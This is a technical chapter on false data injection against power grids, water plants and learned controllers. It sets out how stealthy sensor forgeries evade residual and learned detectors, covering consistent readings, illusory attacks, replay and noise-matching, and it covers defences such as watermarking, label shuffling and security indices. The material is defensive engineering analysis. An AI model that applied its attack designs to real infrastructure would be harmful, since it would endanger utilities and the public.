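The linear model is only an approximation for a large grid. Real power flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angles, so the possible sets of readings form a curved surface. If *h(x)* gives the readings that belong to state *x*, and *R* is the covariance of the meter errors, the usual test statistic is

$$r(z) = \min_x\,(z - h(x))^T R^{-1} (z - h(x))$$

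Xiao and Weng interpret this as the squared distance from the readings to the surface, in units of noise (*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, 2026). Any false set of readings on the surface passes. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2017) notes that an attacker who knows *h* can report exactly the readings that another state would produce.

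Curvature makes a roughly forged reading easier to catch. The pump described earlier produces 50 metres of head at zero flow and 47.5 metres at 0.05 cubic metres per second. An attacker who reports a flow of 0.08 must also report a head of 43.6 metres to match the curve. Extending the curve in a straight line from 0.05 gives 44.5 metres, which is 0.9 metres too high. The error grows with the square of the change in flow, so a change a third as large would produce an error of only 0.1 metres, well within a pressure gauge's accuracy.

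Xiao and Weng tested whether an attacker can get close enough to the surface without knowing the grid's layout or line properties. The attacker had past measurements and knew the general form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every grid. The tests used six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, real demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility, and 2 percent meter noise. Both detectors in the table had thresholds that let 95 percent of true readings pass. Size 1 in the table is the false shift used in the main tests.

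| Relative size of the false shift | Passed the chi-squared test | Passed a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At size 1, the false readings passed about as often as true ones. The learned detector, a neural network that flags readings it reproduces poorly, did slightly worse than the physical test, so replacing the test with a network would not solve the problem.

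The experiment tested only detectors that judge each set of readings alone. Comparing each set with the previous ones might reveal a shift that starts abruptly. Xiao and Weng also measured changes in the estimated state, not damage to a grid. Still, the experiment is good evidence that keeping the network diagram secret gives little protection. Protecting old measurements, which utilities now routinely send to outside analytics companies, is more useful. The false readings passed less often when the attacker had 144 past sets instead of 1,440. In the 14-bus grid, the success rate also fell sharply when the attacker could alter too few meters.

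### False readings that also look ordinary

A physically possible reading can still be unusual. If consumers of the example tank have never drawn more than 0.022 cubic metres per second, a sudden demand of 0.03 is suspicious even though the mass balance holds. False readings can pass a test that compares them with normal operation only if they are as likely as true ones.

The illusory attacks mentioned earlier aim for this. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an attacker to reduce a policy's reward under the constraint

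$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

ρ is the probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, and it is zero only if they are identical. When ε is zero, no detector that uses only these sequences can do better than chance.

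For a small divergence *D*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use a bound that applies to every possible detector:

$$P(\text{detection}) - P(\text{false alarm}) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$$

With *D* = 0.01 for the whole sequence, the right side is 0.10. A detector with a 3 percent false alarm rate then catches at most 13 percent of attacks, whatever its design.

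#### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues use an example to show how this constraint limits the attacker. A system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The policy observes the state and chooses one of two actions, and then the run ends. Without an attack, the policy's expected return is 1.

An attacker who always swaps the two states reduces the return to 0, but the policy then observes A in two thirds of runs. Over 30 runs, that would be about 20 observations of A instead of about 10, a difference of nearly four standard deviations.

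To stay undetectable, an attacker has to keep the share of observations that report A at one third. It does this by reporting B whenever the true state is A, and reporting A in half of the runs where the true state is B. The observed frequencies are then exactly right, although two thirds of the observations are false. The expected return is 1/6, because the policy still acts correctly in the remaining third of runs. (Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action would give all three returns.) The undetectable attacker therefore still does five sixths of the possible damage.

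#### Four simulated tasks

The larger tests covered balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and controlling simulated hopping and running robots. Each policy had a detector trained on normal runs, with a CUSUM test set to a 3 percent false positive rate. The detectors caught almost all conventional attacks and very few illusory ones. Conventional attacks did more damage when nothing stopped them, but when Franzmeyer and colleagues counted detected attacks as harmless, illusory attacks did the most damage on average and conventional ones did almost none.

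The researchers had adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so a different detector might catch more false readings. Making the policy itself more robust did little against large false shifts. Randomized smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent at a perturbation limit of 0.05, but by only 15 percent at 0.2.

Ten people also watched videos of the cart and the pendulum and judged whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They recognized the conventional attacks with high accuracy, but labelled illusory attacks suspicious about as often as normal runs. With ten observers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The observers were also new to the systems, so the result is weak evidence about operators who have watched one plant for years.

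### When the plant's own dynamics cause the damage

Consistent readings do the attacker no good if the real plant stays close to the reported one. Suppose the true state *x* and the reported state $\tilde x$ both follow the plant's equation with the same command *u* and the same disturbance *w*:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + g u_k + w_k, \qquad \tilde x_{k+1} = a \tilde x_k + g u_k + w_k$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the command and the disturbance, so the gap between them, *s*, follows

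$$s_{k+1} = a\,s_k$$

The controller cannot correct this gap because it acts only on the reported state. If *a* is 1.1, a gap of 1 millimetre grows to a metre in 73 steps. If *a* is 0.9, the gap shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the attack's effect fades.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022) proved in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that an attacker can push a nonlinear plant arbitrarily far while staying as close to undetectable as desired. This holds if the plant is unstable without its controller, so that small differences grow, and stable with it, so that small differences fade. The second condition hides the attack because the false readings look like those of an ordinary controlled plant that started from a slightly different state, and the effect of that difference soon disappears.

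Khazraei and colleagues explain that, as a result, a nonlinear plant with a camera-based controller is more vulnerable when it diverges faster without control and when its controller settles it faster. A better controller makes normal behaviour more regular, so the false readings converge to that behaviour sooner. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the attack's design doesn't depend on the controller.

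The theorem in Khazraei and Pajic's paper assumes a powerful attacker, who controls every sensor and knows the plant's equations. The attacker must also know the true state of a nonlinear plant, but not of a linear one. Khazraei and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know the state. If the plant is nonlinear, that attacker has to accept a higher risk of detection to do more damage.

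Both papers tested the idea on a simulated inverted pendulum. In Khazraei and Pajic's test, the pendulum fell over while the residuals kept their usual distribution. Khazraei and colleagues used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which computes the torque from camera images and the measured turning speed. The attacker again drove the pendulum out of its safe range. They also attacked a learned lane-keeping policy in a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second. Over 1,000 runs, chi-squared and CUSUM detectors with a 5 percent false alarm rate raised no more alarms during the attack than before it. The attacker had to replace the camera images in software, which is much harder than shining a light at a camera.

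A hidden error still accumulates in the car, even though the car doesn't diverge on its own as a pendulum does. If the reported heading is wrong by 0.001 radians, the car drifts sideways at 2.5 centimetres per second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute. In the example tank, a constant false outflow likewise makes the gap between the true and reported levels grow steadily, which is why the false story about consumer demand worked.

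A plant that settles by itself is safer, but not guaranteed to be safe. With *a* = 0.9, for example, an attacker who hides a small additional error below the threshold at every step can still build up a gap ten times the size of each addition. Khazraei and colleagues caution that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they leave the protection a stable plant offers to later work.

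### Learning the plant better than the attacker

All of these attacks need a model of the plant, and an attacker who learned it by eavesdropping will have an imperfect one. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) examines when a policy with no physical model can detect the imperfections. In the paper, the attacker first eavesdrops, then cuts the policy off from the plant and sends it states generated by the attacker's model.

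The policy has learned a Q-function, $\hat Q(x,u)$, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *u* in state *x*. After each step it computes

$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \max_{u'} \hat Q(x',u')$$

where *r* is the reward, *x′* is the next reported state and γ is the discount factor. The test averages *d* separately for each state and action. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the error in $\hat Q$, and let Φ be the smallest error, over all states and actions, that the attacker's model causes in the expected value of the next step. In the long run, the averages stay within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ without an attack and are at least $\Phi - (1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ during one. The two ranges don't overlap if

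$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. When it holds, the test has a high probability of eventually detecting the attack without false alarms. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ is zero and the condition cannot hold.

They also proved that the policy's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's listening time, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality. In a simulated random walk with 11 states, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was indeed a straight line.

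The constant of proportionality is the weak point for a real plant because it grows as $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. That is about 9 for the γ of 0.4 in the simulation and about 4 million for a γ of 0.99, the value in the earlier worked example for learned controllers. An attacker who is active only part of the time makes the problem worse, because Φ then counts only in proportion to the time the attack runs. If it runs a tenth of the time, the error in $\hat Q$ has to be ten times smaller, which takes about a hundred times as much data if the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The guarantee also applies only over the long run, while a tank can overflow in minutes. The result is more useful as a warning about how much an eavesdropper gains from each extra month of listening than as a detector to install.

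### What breaks the disguise

#### A sensor the attacker does not control

If the attacker cannot alter some of the meters, the false change has to be zero on all of them. With $H_P$ as the rows of *H* that belong to those meters, the attacker needs a nonzero *c* with

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

No such *c* exists if the protected meters alone determine the state. In the pipe example, each protected meter narrows the choice of *c*.

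| Meters the attacker cannot alter | Example of false readings that still balance |
|---|---|
| none | 12, 7, 5 |
| inflow | 10, 7, 3 |
| first outflow | 11, 6, 5 |
| any two | none |

*Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) gives a stricter rule for grids: the attacker cannot shift any part of the state that an unaltered meter depends on. The second row of the table is an exception, because the errors in the two outflows cancel in the inflow. The practical conclusion still holds for grids, where an attacker who controls one region must leave the state at its border unchanged, so protected meters confine the false state estimate to a smaller area.

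For the moving plants, the attacker must control every sensor that would show the growing gap. Khazraei and Pajic derive the smallest set of sensors that suffices for linear plants. One protected sensor that responds to every growing pattern is enough to expose the attack.

Even when a protected sensor exposes a contradiction, the software can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Liu and colleagues describe a common routine that removes the reading with the largest normalized residual and repeats the test until the remaining readings pass. Suppose the inlet pipe has a second, protected meter that correctly reads 10, while the attacker makes the other three meters report 12, 7 and 5. If the meters are equally accurate, the best-fit inflow is 11.2, and the correct meter has the largest normalized residual. The routine removes it, and the three false readings balance perfectly. The software should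 therefore never automatically discard a protected reading because it disagrees with several unprotected ones.

#### A relation the attacker missed

*Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that methods based on the measurement equations alone cannot find such attacks, and that a defender has to add further structural and physical constraints. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, the attack appears to a grid operator as demand moving from some buses to others while the total stays the same. A defender could check for this by comparing the apparent demand with readings from a factory's own electricity meter.

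In the example tank, a real 50 percent rise in demand would lower the pressure in the pipes downstream. An attacker who faked the rise but forgot the downstream gauge would be exposed within seconds. Relying on the attacker to forget is risky, because an attacker can find undocumented relations between sensors in recorded readings. The check is much more dependable if the gauge is also on a network that the attacker cannot reach.

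#### Effects outside the readings

A pendulum still falls and a tank still overflows when the readings are false, so the deception is eventually exposed, but this may happen too late to prevent damage. By the time the tank overflows, only 3 cubic metres of extra water have entered it, far too little to notice in monthly bills. A water detector on the floor reacts only after the spill has begun. The separately wired float switch trips about 50 seconds before the spill, which gives its valve enough time to close.

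#### Finding the gaps in advance

The coverage table includes only errors in one reading at a time, so it has to be extended to groups. One break-in at a shared network, manufacturer or maintenance contractor could reach several sensors. For each such group, the engineer can compute which combined changes leave every residual at zero, then run the policy on them in a simulator. In the example tank, the vulnerable group is the level and outflow readings, and moving either one to a separate network removes the vulnerability. If no sensor can be moved or added, the engineer can create a relation that the attacker doesn't know, for instance by adding small secret variations to the plant's commands.

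## Using secret signals and changes to expose forged readings

The undetectable forgeries described so far work because the attacker knows as much as the defender about the plant's physics and past readings. But the defender also controls the plant, and can make secret changes that give it information the attacker lacks. If software secretly opens the example tank's inlet a little wider for a minute, a true level reading rises slightly more than it otherwise would. An attacker who doesn't know about the change has no reason to fake the extra rise.

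### Watermarking the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed this defence, now called physical watermarking, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). Their attacker records normal readings and plays them back while damaging the plant.

A Kalman filter may not detect the switch to a recording, because the effect of its earlier estimate fades. Suppose the filter in the example tank has a gain of 0.2 and the policy corrects a tenth of any level error per reading. With each reading, the gap between the filter's present estimate and its estimate when the recording was made shrinks to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its previous size. After 14 readings, 1 percent of the gap is left and the residuals look normal.

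The remedy is to add a small random signal *m* to the policy's command:

$$u_k = \pi(o_k) + m_k$$

The detector uses the secret signal *m* to predict the next reading. True readings contain the effect of the current signal, so their residuals stay normal. A replayed recording contains the effect of an old signal, which doesn't match the prediction, so the residuals stay larger than normal for as long as the replay lasts. In the KTH heater experiment, noise added inside the controller exposed the attacker in a similar way.

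### How long detection takes in the example tank

Suppose demand was 10 percent higher yesterday than it is today, and an attacker replays yesterday's readings, which all agree with each other. The policy lets in 10 percent too much water, and the tank overflows after 25 minutes.

Now suppose the software adds or subtracts 0.001 cubic metres per second, 5 percent of the normal inflow, choosing at random each minute. This moves the true level by 6 millimetres up or down in that minute. For minute *j*, let $s_j$ be +1 or −1 for the direction of the signal, and let $r_j$ be the measured level change minus the change expected without the signal. The test averages their product over *n* minutes:

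$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j r_j$$

With true readings, *D* averages 6 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 7.1/√*n* because each level change combines the noise of two readings. With a recording, *D* averages zero, with a standard deviation of 9.3/√*n* because the old signal adds to the noise. After 40 minutes, an alarm limit of 3.4 millimetres has a 1 percent chance of error in each case.

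| Signal, share of normal inflow | Level change per minute | Time to detect a replay | Typical extra movement of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3 mm | 2 hours 11 minutes | 3 mm |
| 5% | 6 mm | 40 minutes | 6 mm |
| 10% | 12 mm | 17 minutes | 11 mm |

Only the largest of these signals exposes the replay before the tank overflows. The last column shows part of the downside, assuming that the policy closes the valve linearly as the level rises. The valve also reverses its small adjustment about 720 times a day, which adds wear. In Mo and Sinopoli's setting, the loss of control performance is proportional to the signal's variance, so doubling the signal's amplitude quadruples the loss. The 40-minute test also raises a false alarm about every three days.

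A more precise sensor helps more than a larger signal. The inflow meter is precise enough to show the direction of a 5 percent change clearly. A replayed inflow reading has an even chance of matching that direction in any one minute, so the chance that it matches for seven minutes in a row is below 1 percent. But an attacker can leave that meter alone and replay only the level and the outflow, and detection then takes as long as the table shows.

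### Forgeries that carry the signal

Watermarking exposes only forgeries that lack the current signal.

| How the attacker produces the false level | Contains the current signal? |
|---|---|
| Replays an old recording | no |
| Simulates the tank without live data | no |
| Subtracts a fixed or growing amount from the true reading | yes |
| Calculates it from the live inflow or valve command | yes |

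The third row covers the original 0.4-metre attack on the example tank and the gradual one. The fourth covers the attack with invented consumer demand, because that attacker calculates the false level from the true inflow. Watermarking would therefore have stopped none of these three attacks, and an engineer should treat it as a defence only against replays and simulated readings.

An attacker who knows the model and sees the commands can calculate the signal's effect and add it to any forgery. A device close to the valve should therefore add the signal, and the detector should hold the same random sequence, so that the marked command never crosses the plant network. The inflow reading also needs protection because it reveals the signal. An eavesdropper can also use random signals to learn how the plant responds to commands, which makes a later forgery easier.

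### A watermark for virtual power plants

Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, apply the idea to companies that run many small batteries and solar installations as if they were one power station. Such a company usually has no model of the local grid. It can still change the power output of some devices slightly and look for the effect in the voltages at others:

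$$\Delta V = x_p\,\Delta P + x_q\,\Delta Q + e$$

Here Δ*P* and Δ*Q* are the secret changes in active and reactive power, and *e* is noise. The method estimates the sensitivities $x_p$ and $x_q$ from measured responses, so it needs no grid map. An engineer should estimate them during a period known to be free of attacks, because values fitted to forged voltages would reflect the forged data instead of the grid's real behavior.

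The detector multiplies the observed voltage changes by the expected ones and adds up the products. If the alarm limit is halfway between the average sums with and without the signal, the test is right 99 percent of the time once the square root of the expected changes' summed squares reaches 4.65 times the noise. Algikar and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean that the detector finds the signal during an attack. Elsewhere this is called a missed attack, so their false-alarm setting is not comparable with those of other detectors.

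A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the size of the changes, guided by a game-theory model that keeps an estimate of the type of attacker. In simulations of grids with 13 and 123 buses, the agent learned to use signals about a tenth as large without losing detection performance. The simulated attackers falsified voltages, altered power settings or blocked data. They could adapt to the detector's earlier decisions, but only within preset forms of attack. The simulations did not include attackers who try to suppress the signal, or replay attacks, which watermarking was invented to detect.

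### Moving-target defence

A moving-target defence changes the plant or its data system so that the attacker's model goes out of date. In the triangle of power lines, the false readings of 65, 30 and 35 megawatts passed because the first equalled the sum of the other two. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, work out what happens when one line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, is halved. With $P_{ij}$ as the flow from substation *i* to substation *j*, the relation changes as follows:

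$$P_{13} = P_{12} + P_{23} \quad\longrightarrow\quad P_{13} = 0.5\,P_{12} + P_{23}$$

The old forgery now fails by 15 megawatts, because half of 30, plus 35, is 50 instead of 65. Grid operators can make such changes with devices that adjust a line's impedance. The choice of line matters, because halving all three reactances would leave the relation unchanged and the forgery would still pass.

Each change also moves the real power flows, possibly away from the cheapest arrangement. The attacker can learn the new relation by collecting enough new readings, so the operator has to change the lines again before that happens.

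Secretly changing which sensors are used, or the plant's settings, works similarly. If a tank has five gauges and the software secretly picks three for each check, an attacker who has forged two can't be sure that most of the chosen readings will be forged. Secretly changing the tank's target level acts as a slow watermark, because a replayed recording won't follow the change in the true level.

#### ROAM

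*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the labels on the grid's sensor readings without changing the grid itself. A data concentrator, the computer that collects the readings, swaps their labels before sending them to the control centre, which swaps the labels back. If an attacker on the link between the two tries to change one sensor's reading, they usually change another's instead, and the misplaced error is more likely to contradict the physics. Shuffling can't help if the attacker alters a reading before it reaches the concentrator, because the control centre will then assign the false value to the sensor the attacker chose.

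The control centre can restore the labels by using a shared secret number (a seed) or by predicting each reading and finding the best match. The table gives results for a simulated 14-bus grid with every sensor shuffled. An "undetected hit" is a false value that reaches its intended sensor and escapes the residual test. Without shuffling, the rate of undetected hits was 31 percent.

| How the control centre restores labels | Undetected hits | Time needed |
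|---|---|---|
| Secret seed | 0.9% | 1.5 ms |
| Prediction and matching | 2.0% | 91 ms |
| Seed for 60%, prediction for 40% | 1.3% | 18 ms |

Shuffling can do more harm than good if an attacker steals the seed. With a fifth of the sensors shuffled and the seed stolen, undetected hits rose to 46 percent, because wrongly restored labels put some false values back on their targets. The mixed method should limit this damage to the sensors that use the seed, but Haider and colleagues left testing this for later work.

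In ROAM, a reinforcement-learning agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore them. In tests on three simulated grids, a second agent learned to attack it and could see the share of sensors shuffled and the share restored by seed. Undetected hits stayed between 1.1 and 2.6 percent. This is a real test against an adapting attacker, but the measure overstates the protection because it leaves out the harm from false values that land on the wrong sensor. On the 118-bus grid, the error in the recovered readings at the attacker's targets rose from 5 percent under ordinary attacks to 21 percent under the learned one, so a policy using those readings would still be acting on wrong values.

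The agent also ran on a real-time simulator of the 118-bus grid with 18 virtual sensors and one physical one, reshuffling the labels every three seconds. It detected 83 percent of a coordinated attack, compared with about 93 percent in the ordinary simulations. The threat model excludes an attacker who can work out the labels within one data frame (17 to 33 milliseconds). The margin is thin, because the control centre's own matching takes 17 to 92 milliseconds and would take less time on faster computers.

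#### BALLAST

Defenders can also change network addresses, but this can disturb the plant if a command gets lost on the way. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network trained on five days of normal SWaT records to forecast how each proposed address change would affect water levels and pH. It rejects a change if the forecast, with a safety margin, leaves the permitted range. After training, it rejected about one proposal in ten. When it accepts a change, it keeps the old addresses working for another 16 milliseconds so that messages already on their way can arrive.

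The tests used a simulator of SWaT, with 50 runs of 30 minutes for each method. "Successful probes" are the times the attacker reached a live address while searching for devices, and tracking error is how far the pH strayed from its target.

| Method | Successful probes | Tracking error | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 99.5% | 0.042 | 0 |
| Changes every minute, no safety check | 35.2% | 1.920 | 16 |
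| Earlier learned method, no safety check | 12.4% | 0.920 | 5 |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0.048 | 0 |

The safety check sacrifices little secrecy and avoids most of the disturbance. But 50 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 5.8 percent per run, or nearly three violations a day.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also tested an attacker who used machine learning to predict the next address. Randomizing the timing and pattern of the changes cut the attacker's success rate from 45 to 8 percent, compared with 3 percent for random guessing. BALLAST slows an attacker who is still looking for the right device, but not one who already has the real address. Its physical check also accepts false readings and command logs that together satisfy the mass balance.

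### Finding flaws in consistent forgeries

Two detectors from 2026 look for mistakes in the forgery without touching the plant.

The null-space alignment method of Li and colleagues, published in June, looks for errors in the attacker's model. In the example of one pipe feeding two others, inflow minus both outflows contains only noise when the readings are true. A forger who learned this relation from noisy recordings gets it slightly wrong, and the error shows up in the result. The method finds such combinations of readings from past data, so the defender needs no exact grid model. It preserves the physical relation by dividing each complete set of readings by a single number and subtracting the average, whereas many detectors first rescale each sensor separately, which changes the relation.

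The visible error grows with the size of the forgery and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data the attacker has recorded. An attacker therefore needs a hundred times as much data to hide a forgery ten times as large equally well. An attacker with the exact model leaves no visible error.

The tests used small forgeries, designed by the same researchers, on four simulated grids with 14 to 118 buses. The forgeries pushed the estimated state off by more than 5 percent while the ordinary residual stayed low. On all four grids, the new detector clearly showed the attack period and a standard outlier detector missed it. The new detector worked with sensor noise up to about 1 percent of the nominal value, but the attacker did not try to evade it.

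Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, released in October, look for missing noise. A neural network trained to minimize squared error learns to produce the average of all the readings *z* that fit its input *c*:

$$G^*(c) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]$$

Averaging removes the random scatter of real meters, so the forged readings fit the physics too well. The usual chi-squared test misses them because it raises an alarm only when the residuals are too large. The remedy is to also raise an alarm when the residuals are too small. On the 14-bus grid, the test statistic normally had a median of 40, and the new test accepted values from 25 to 60. The medians under attack were between 2 and 10.

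The two-sided test caught 89 to 99 percent of forgeries from three kinds of neural network on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids, with a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent. The usual test caught at most 5 percent of the forgeries. The attacker couldn't reliably evade both of the two-sided test's limits by stopping a network's training at any stage, including early, while its output was still rough. The test caught only 70 to 88 percent of one kind of forgery when the meter noise was correlated or not Gaussian.

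The attackers in these tests did not know about the lower limit. An attacker who did could easily add random noise of the right size, and Liu and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. The lower limit is still worth having because it takes very little computation and can also reveal a gauge that has stuck while the plant is steady.

### What a learned policy does with the signals

A policy reacts to the effects of a watermark as it does to any other disturbance. In the example tank, a signal of 5 percent of normal inflow moves the level by 6 millimetres, and the linear valve policy responds by changing the inflow by 3 percent. It responds about as strongly to ordinary sensor noise, so a policy trained with realistic noise probably doesn't need retraining. A larger signal, or a policy that switches a pump on and off, needs checking. Near the switching level, a few millimetres can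 cause an extra pump start. Simulating a few days with the signal running will show how many extra starts it causes.

If retraining is necessary, each training run should use a new random sequence, because the policy could memorize a repeated one. The policy should not receive the signal as an input, because it would learn to cancel the signal to keep the level steady, which earns the most reward. The detector would then find no trace of the signal in true readings. The software should add the signal after the policy computes its command.

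Even a policy that isn't given the signal partly corrects its effect. In the tank, these corrections reduce the 6-millimetre change to 4.7 millimetres by the end of the minute. The detector has to subtract the effect of the policy's own commands, or it will take longer to reach a decision.

Moving-target defences are harder for a policy to handle because they change what its commands do or how its readings arrive. If the operator varies a line's reactance or swaps pumps, the policy should be trained on the whole range of settings. Including the current setting in its inputs may improve control, but the setting must then be sent over a protected path. Shuffled labels must be put back in order before the data reaches the policy, because each input position has a fixed meaning for a neural network. In ROAM's hardware test, the first correctly relabelled data arrived 78 milliseconds after a reshuffle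 on average and 383 milliseconds at worst, so the policy must use the previous values in the meantime. Lost messages leave similar gaps. In the SWaT simulations, purely random address changes lost 15 percent of packets, compared with 0.08 percent for BALLAST.

All three active defences from 2026 use a learned policy to choose the signals or changes, but none was tested with a learned policy also running the plant.

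## Estimating the effort an attacker needs

Secret signals and shuffled labels make forgery harder, though not impossible, by adding to what an attacker has to know or do. To compare such defences, an engineer needs to estimate that extra effort. It is better to estimate six parts of it separately, because a single score would hide too much.

| What the attacker needs | How to estimate it | What raises it |
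|---|---|---|
| Several sensors altered together | Fewest readings to change without breaking a relation, and the break-ins that takes | Extra meters, separate networks and makers |
| Knowledge of the plant | Months of recordings needed before forgeries pass | Protected records, secret changes to the plant |
| Knowledge of the policy and detector | Undetected damage with and without that knowledge | Protected settings, random noise in internal values |
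| Live readings and commands | Number of live signals the forgery has to follow | Secret signals added at the valve, protected meters |
| Precise timing | Longest delay before a late forgery raises an alarm | Relations between fast-changing readings |
| Time undetected | Time from the first false reading to the damage | Tests that accumulate residuals, wider safety margins, manual readings |

An attacker can often substitute one kind of effort for another. On the example tank with a signed CUSUM, someone who alters only the level reading needs about 51 minutes to cause an overflow, but someone who also alters the outflow reading needs less than seven minutes. A separately wired pressure sensor blocks both attacks unless the attacker forges its reading too, which takes a second break-in. An attacker who controls every sensor may not need a plant model, because they can replay a recording of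 normal operation, which is consistent with the physics. The engineer should therefore look for the working combination that takes the least effort.

An attacker on a slow plant doesn't need precise timing. When the attacker on the example tank fakes extra demand, the reported level has to start falling by 1 millimetre per second. If it starts 20 seconds late, the residuals add up to only 20 millimetres, below CUSUM's threshold of 35. Fast equipment leaves less room for delay. *Baiting AI* notes that industrial controllers typically update every 1 to 50 milliseconds, and that in tightly timed motion and safety loops a delay of milliseconds may break a physical relation.

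The time an attack must stay undetected hinders the attacker only if someone checks for the attack during that time. In a simulated chemical reactor, Azzam and colleagues added a slowly growing error to the level reading. The reactor overflowed 34 hours later, and a chi-squared test raised no alarm. An operator who read an independent gauge once per eight-hour shift would have had four chances to notice the error.

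### The security index

The first part of the effort has an exact measure. A reading's security index is the smallest number of sensors, including its own, that an attacker must alter together to change that reading without detection. In a linear plant, undetectable changes have the form *Hc*, so the index of reading *k* is

$$I_k = \min_c \|Hc\|_0 \quad \text{subject to } (Hc)_k \neq 0$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero.

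Suppose a water main divides into pipes A and B, and B then divides into C and D. Meters on all five pipes read 10 litres per second in the main, 4 in A, 6 in B, 4 in C and 2 in D. The readings should satisfy two relations, that the main equals A plus B and that B equals C plus D. An attacker who wants to report 5 in C can also report 1 in D, and both relations still hold, so the index of C is 2. B appears in both relations, so an attacker who changes its reading must also change at least one other reading in each, and its index is 3.

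Now suppose pipes A and C join again downstream, and the engineer installs a meter on the joint pipe. It reads 8. The old forgery fails because its readings for A and C, 4 and 5, add up to 9. The attacker has to alter the joint meter as well, or leave D alone and report 3 in A and 7 in B. Either way, the attacker now has to alter three meters to falsify the reading in C. The table compares this with spending the same money on a second meter for pipe A.

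| Reading | Five meters | Second meter on A | Meter on the joint pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The joint meter does more because it links two parts of the network that the attacker could previously falsify separately. With every index at 3, the software can also correct a false reading from any single meter instead of only detecting it.

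As with the 2*s* condition, the engineer should repeat the calculation, counting break-ins instead of meters. If A, B and C report through the same controller, one break-in can falsify all three, and the joint meter then gives no protection even if nobody can tamper with it. The index also ignores noise, so an attacker who falsifies the example tank's level slowly enough still needs only one sensor.

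### What attackers knew in published tests

Recent research suggests that, of the six parts, knowledge of the plant takes the least effort to obtain. Liu, Ning and Reiter's attacker needed to know the grid's layout and line properties. The attacker in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) knows neither and has no access to the detectors, only past and present readings from the metering sites it controls. A neural network learns from about eight months of hourly records roughly how power flows vary with voltages and angles, then generates false readings that follow the same pattern.

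The test used a simulated grid with 300 buses, 87 of which had metering sites. The data for total demand came from a real US grid operator, but the demand at each bus was synthetic. All detectors had thresholds meant to flag 5 percent of normal hours. The last column of the table shows the sum of the errors in estimated demand at every bus, as a share of total demand.

| Sites controlled | Hours that passed the chi-squared test | Hours that passed ten learned detectors, average | Demand error |
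|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 87 | 82% | 82% | 16% |
| 26 of 87 | 87% | 88% | 20% |
| 52 of 87 | 88% | 89% | 23% |
| 87 of 87 | 77% | 78% | 31% |

These are high rates for an attacker with so little information, especially since the learned detectors were trained on examples of this attack. A check on total demand wouldn't have helped much either, because the errors at individual buses mostly cancelled. Their sizes added up to about 4,100 megawatts on average, but the total was off by only about 30 megawatts.

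Physical checks still helped greatly against attackers who ignored the physics. Random changes to the readings passed one learned detector 90 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of the time after Islam and colleagues gave it the residuals of the power-flow equations as extra inputs. Unaltered sensors also helped. Another attack, which generated complete sets of realistic readings, passed the chi-squared test 96 percent of the time when the attacker controlled every site, and never when the attacker controlled only some.

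The new attack is also easier to detect than the table suggests. With nine sites, the chi-squared test flagged about 18 percent of attacked hours, more than three times the normal rate. If the hours are independent, software that raises an alarm after flagging at least four hours in a day would catch a day-long attack about 63 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about once a month. Islam and colleagues didn't test such a rule. They measured errors in the estimated demand but didn't simulate how the grid's operators or controllers would respond.

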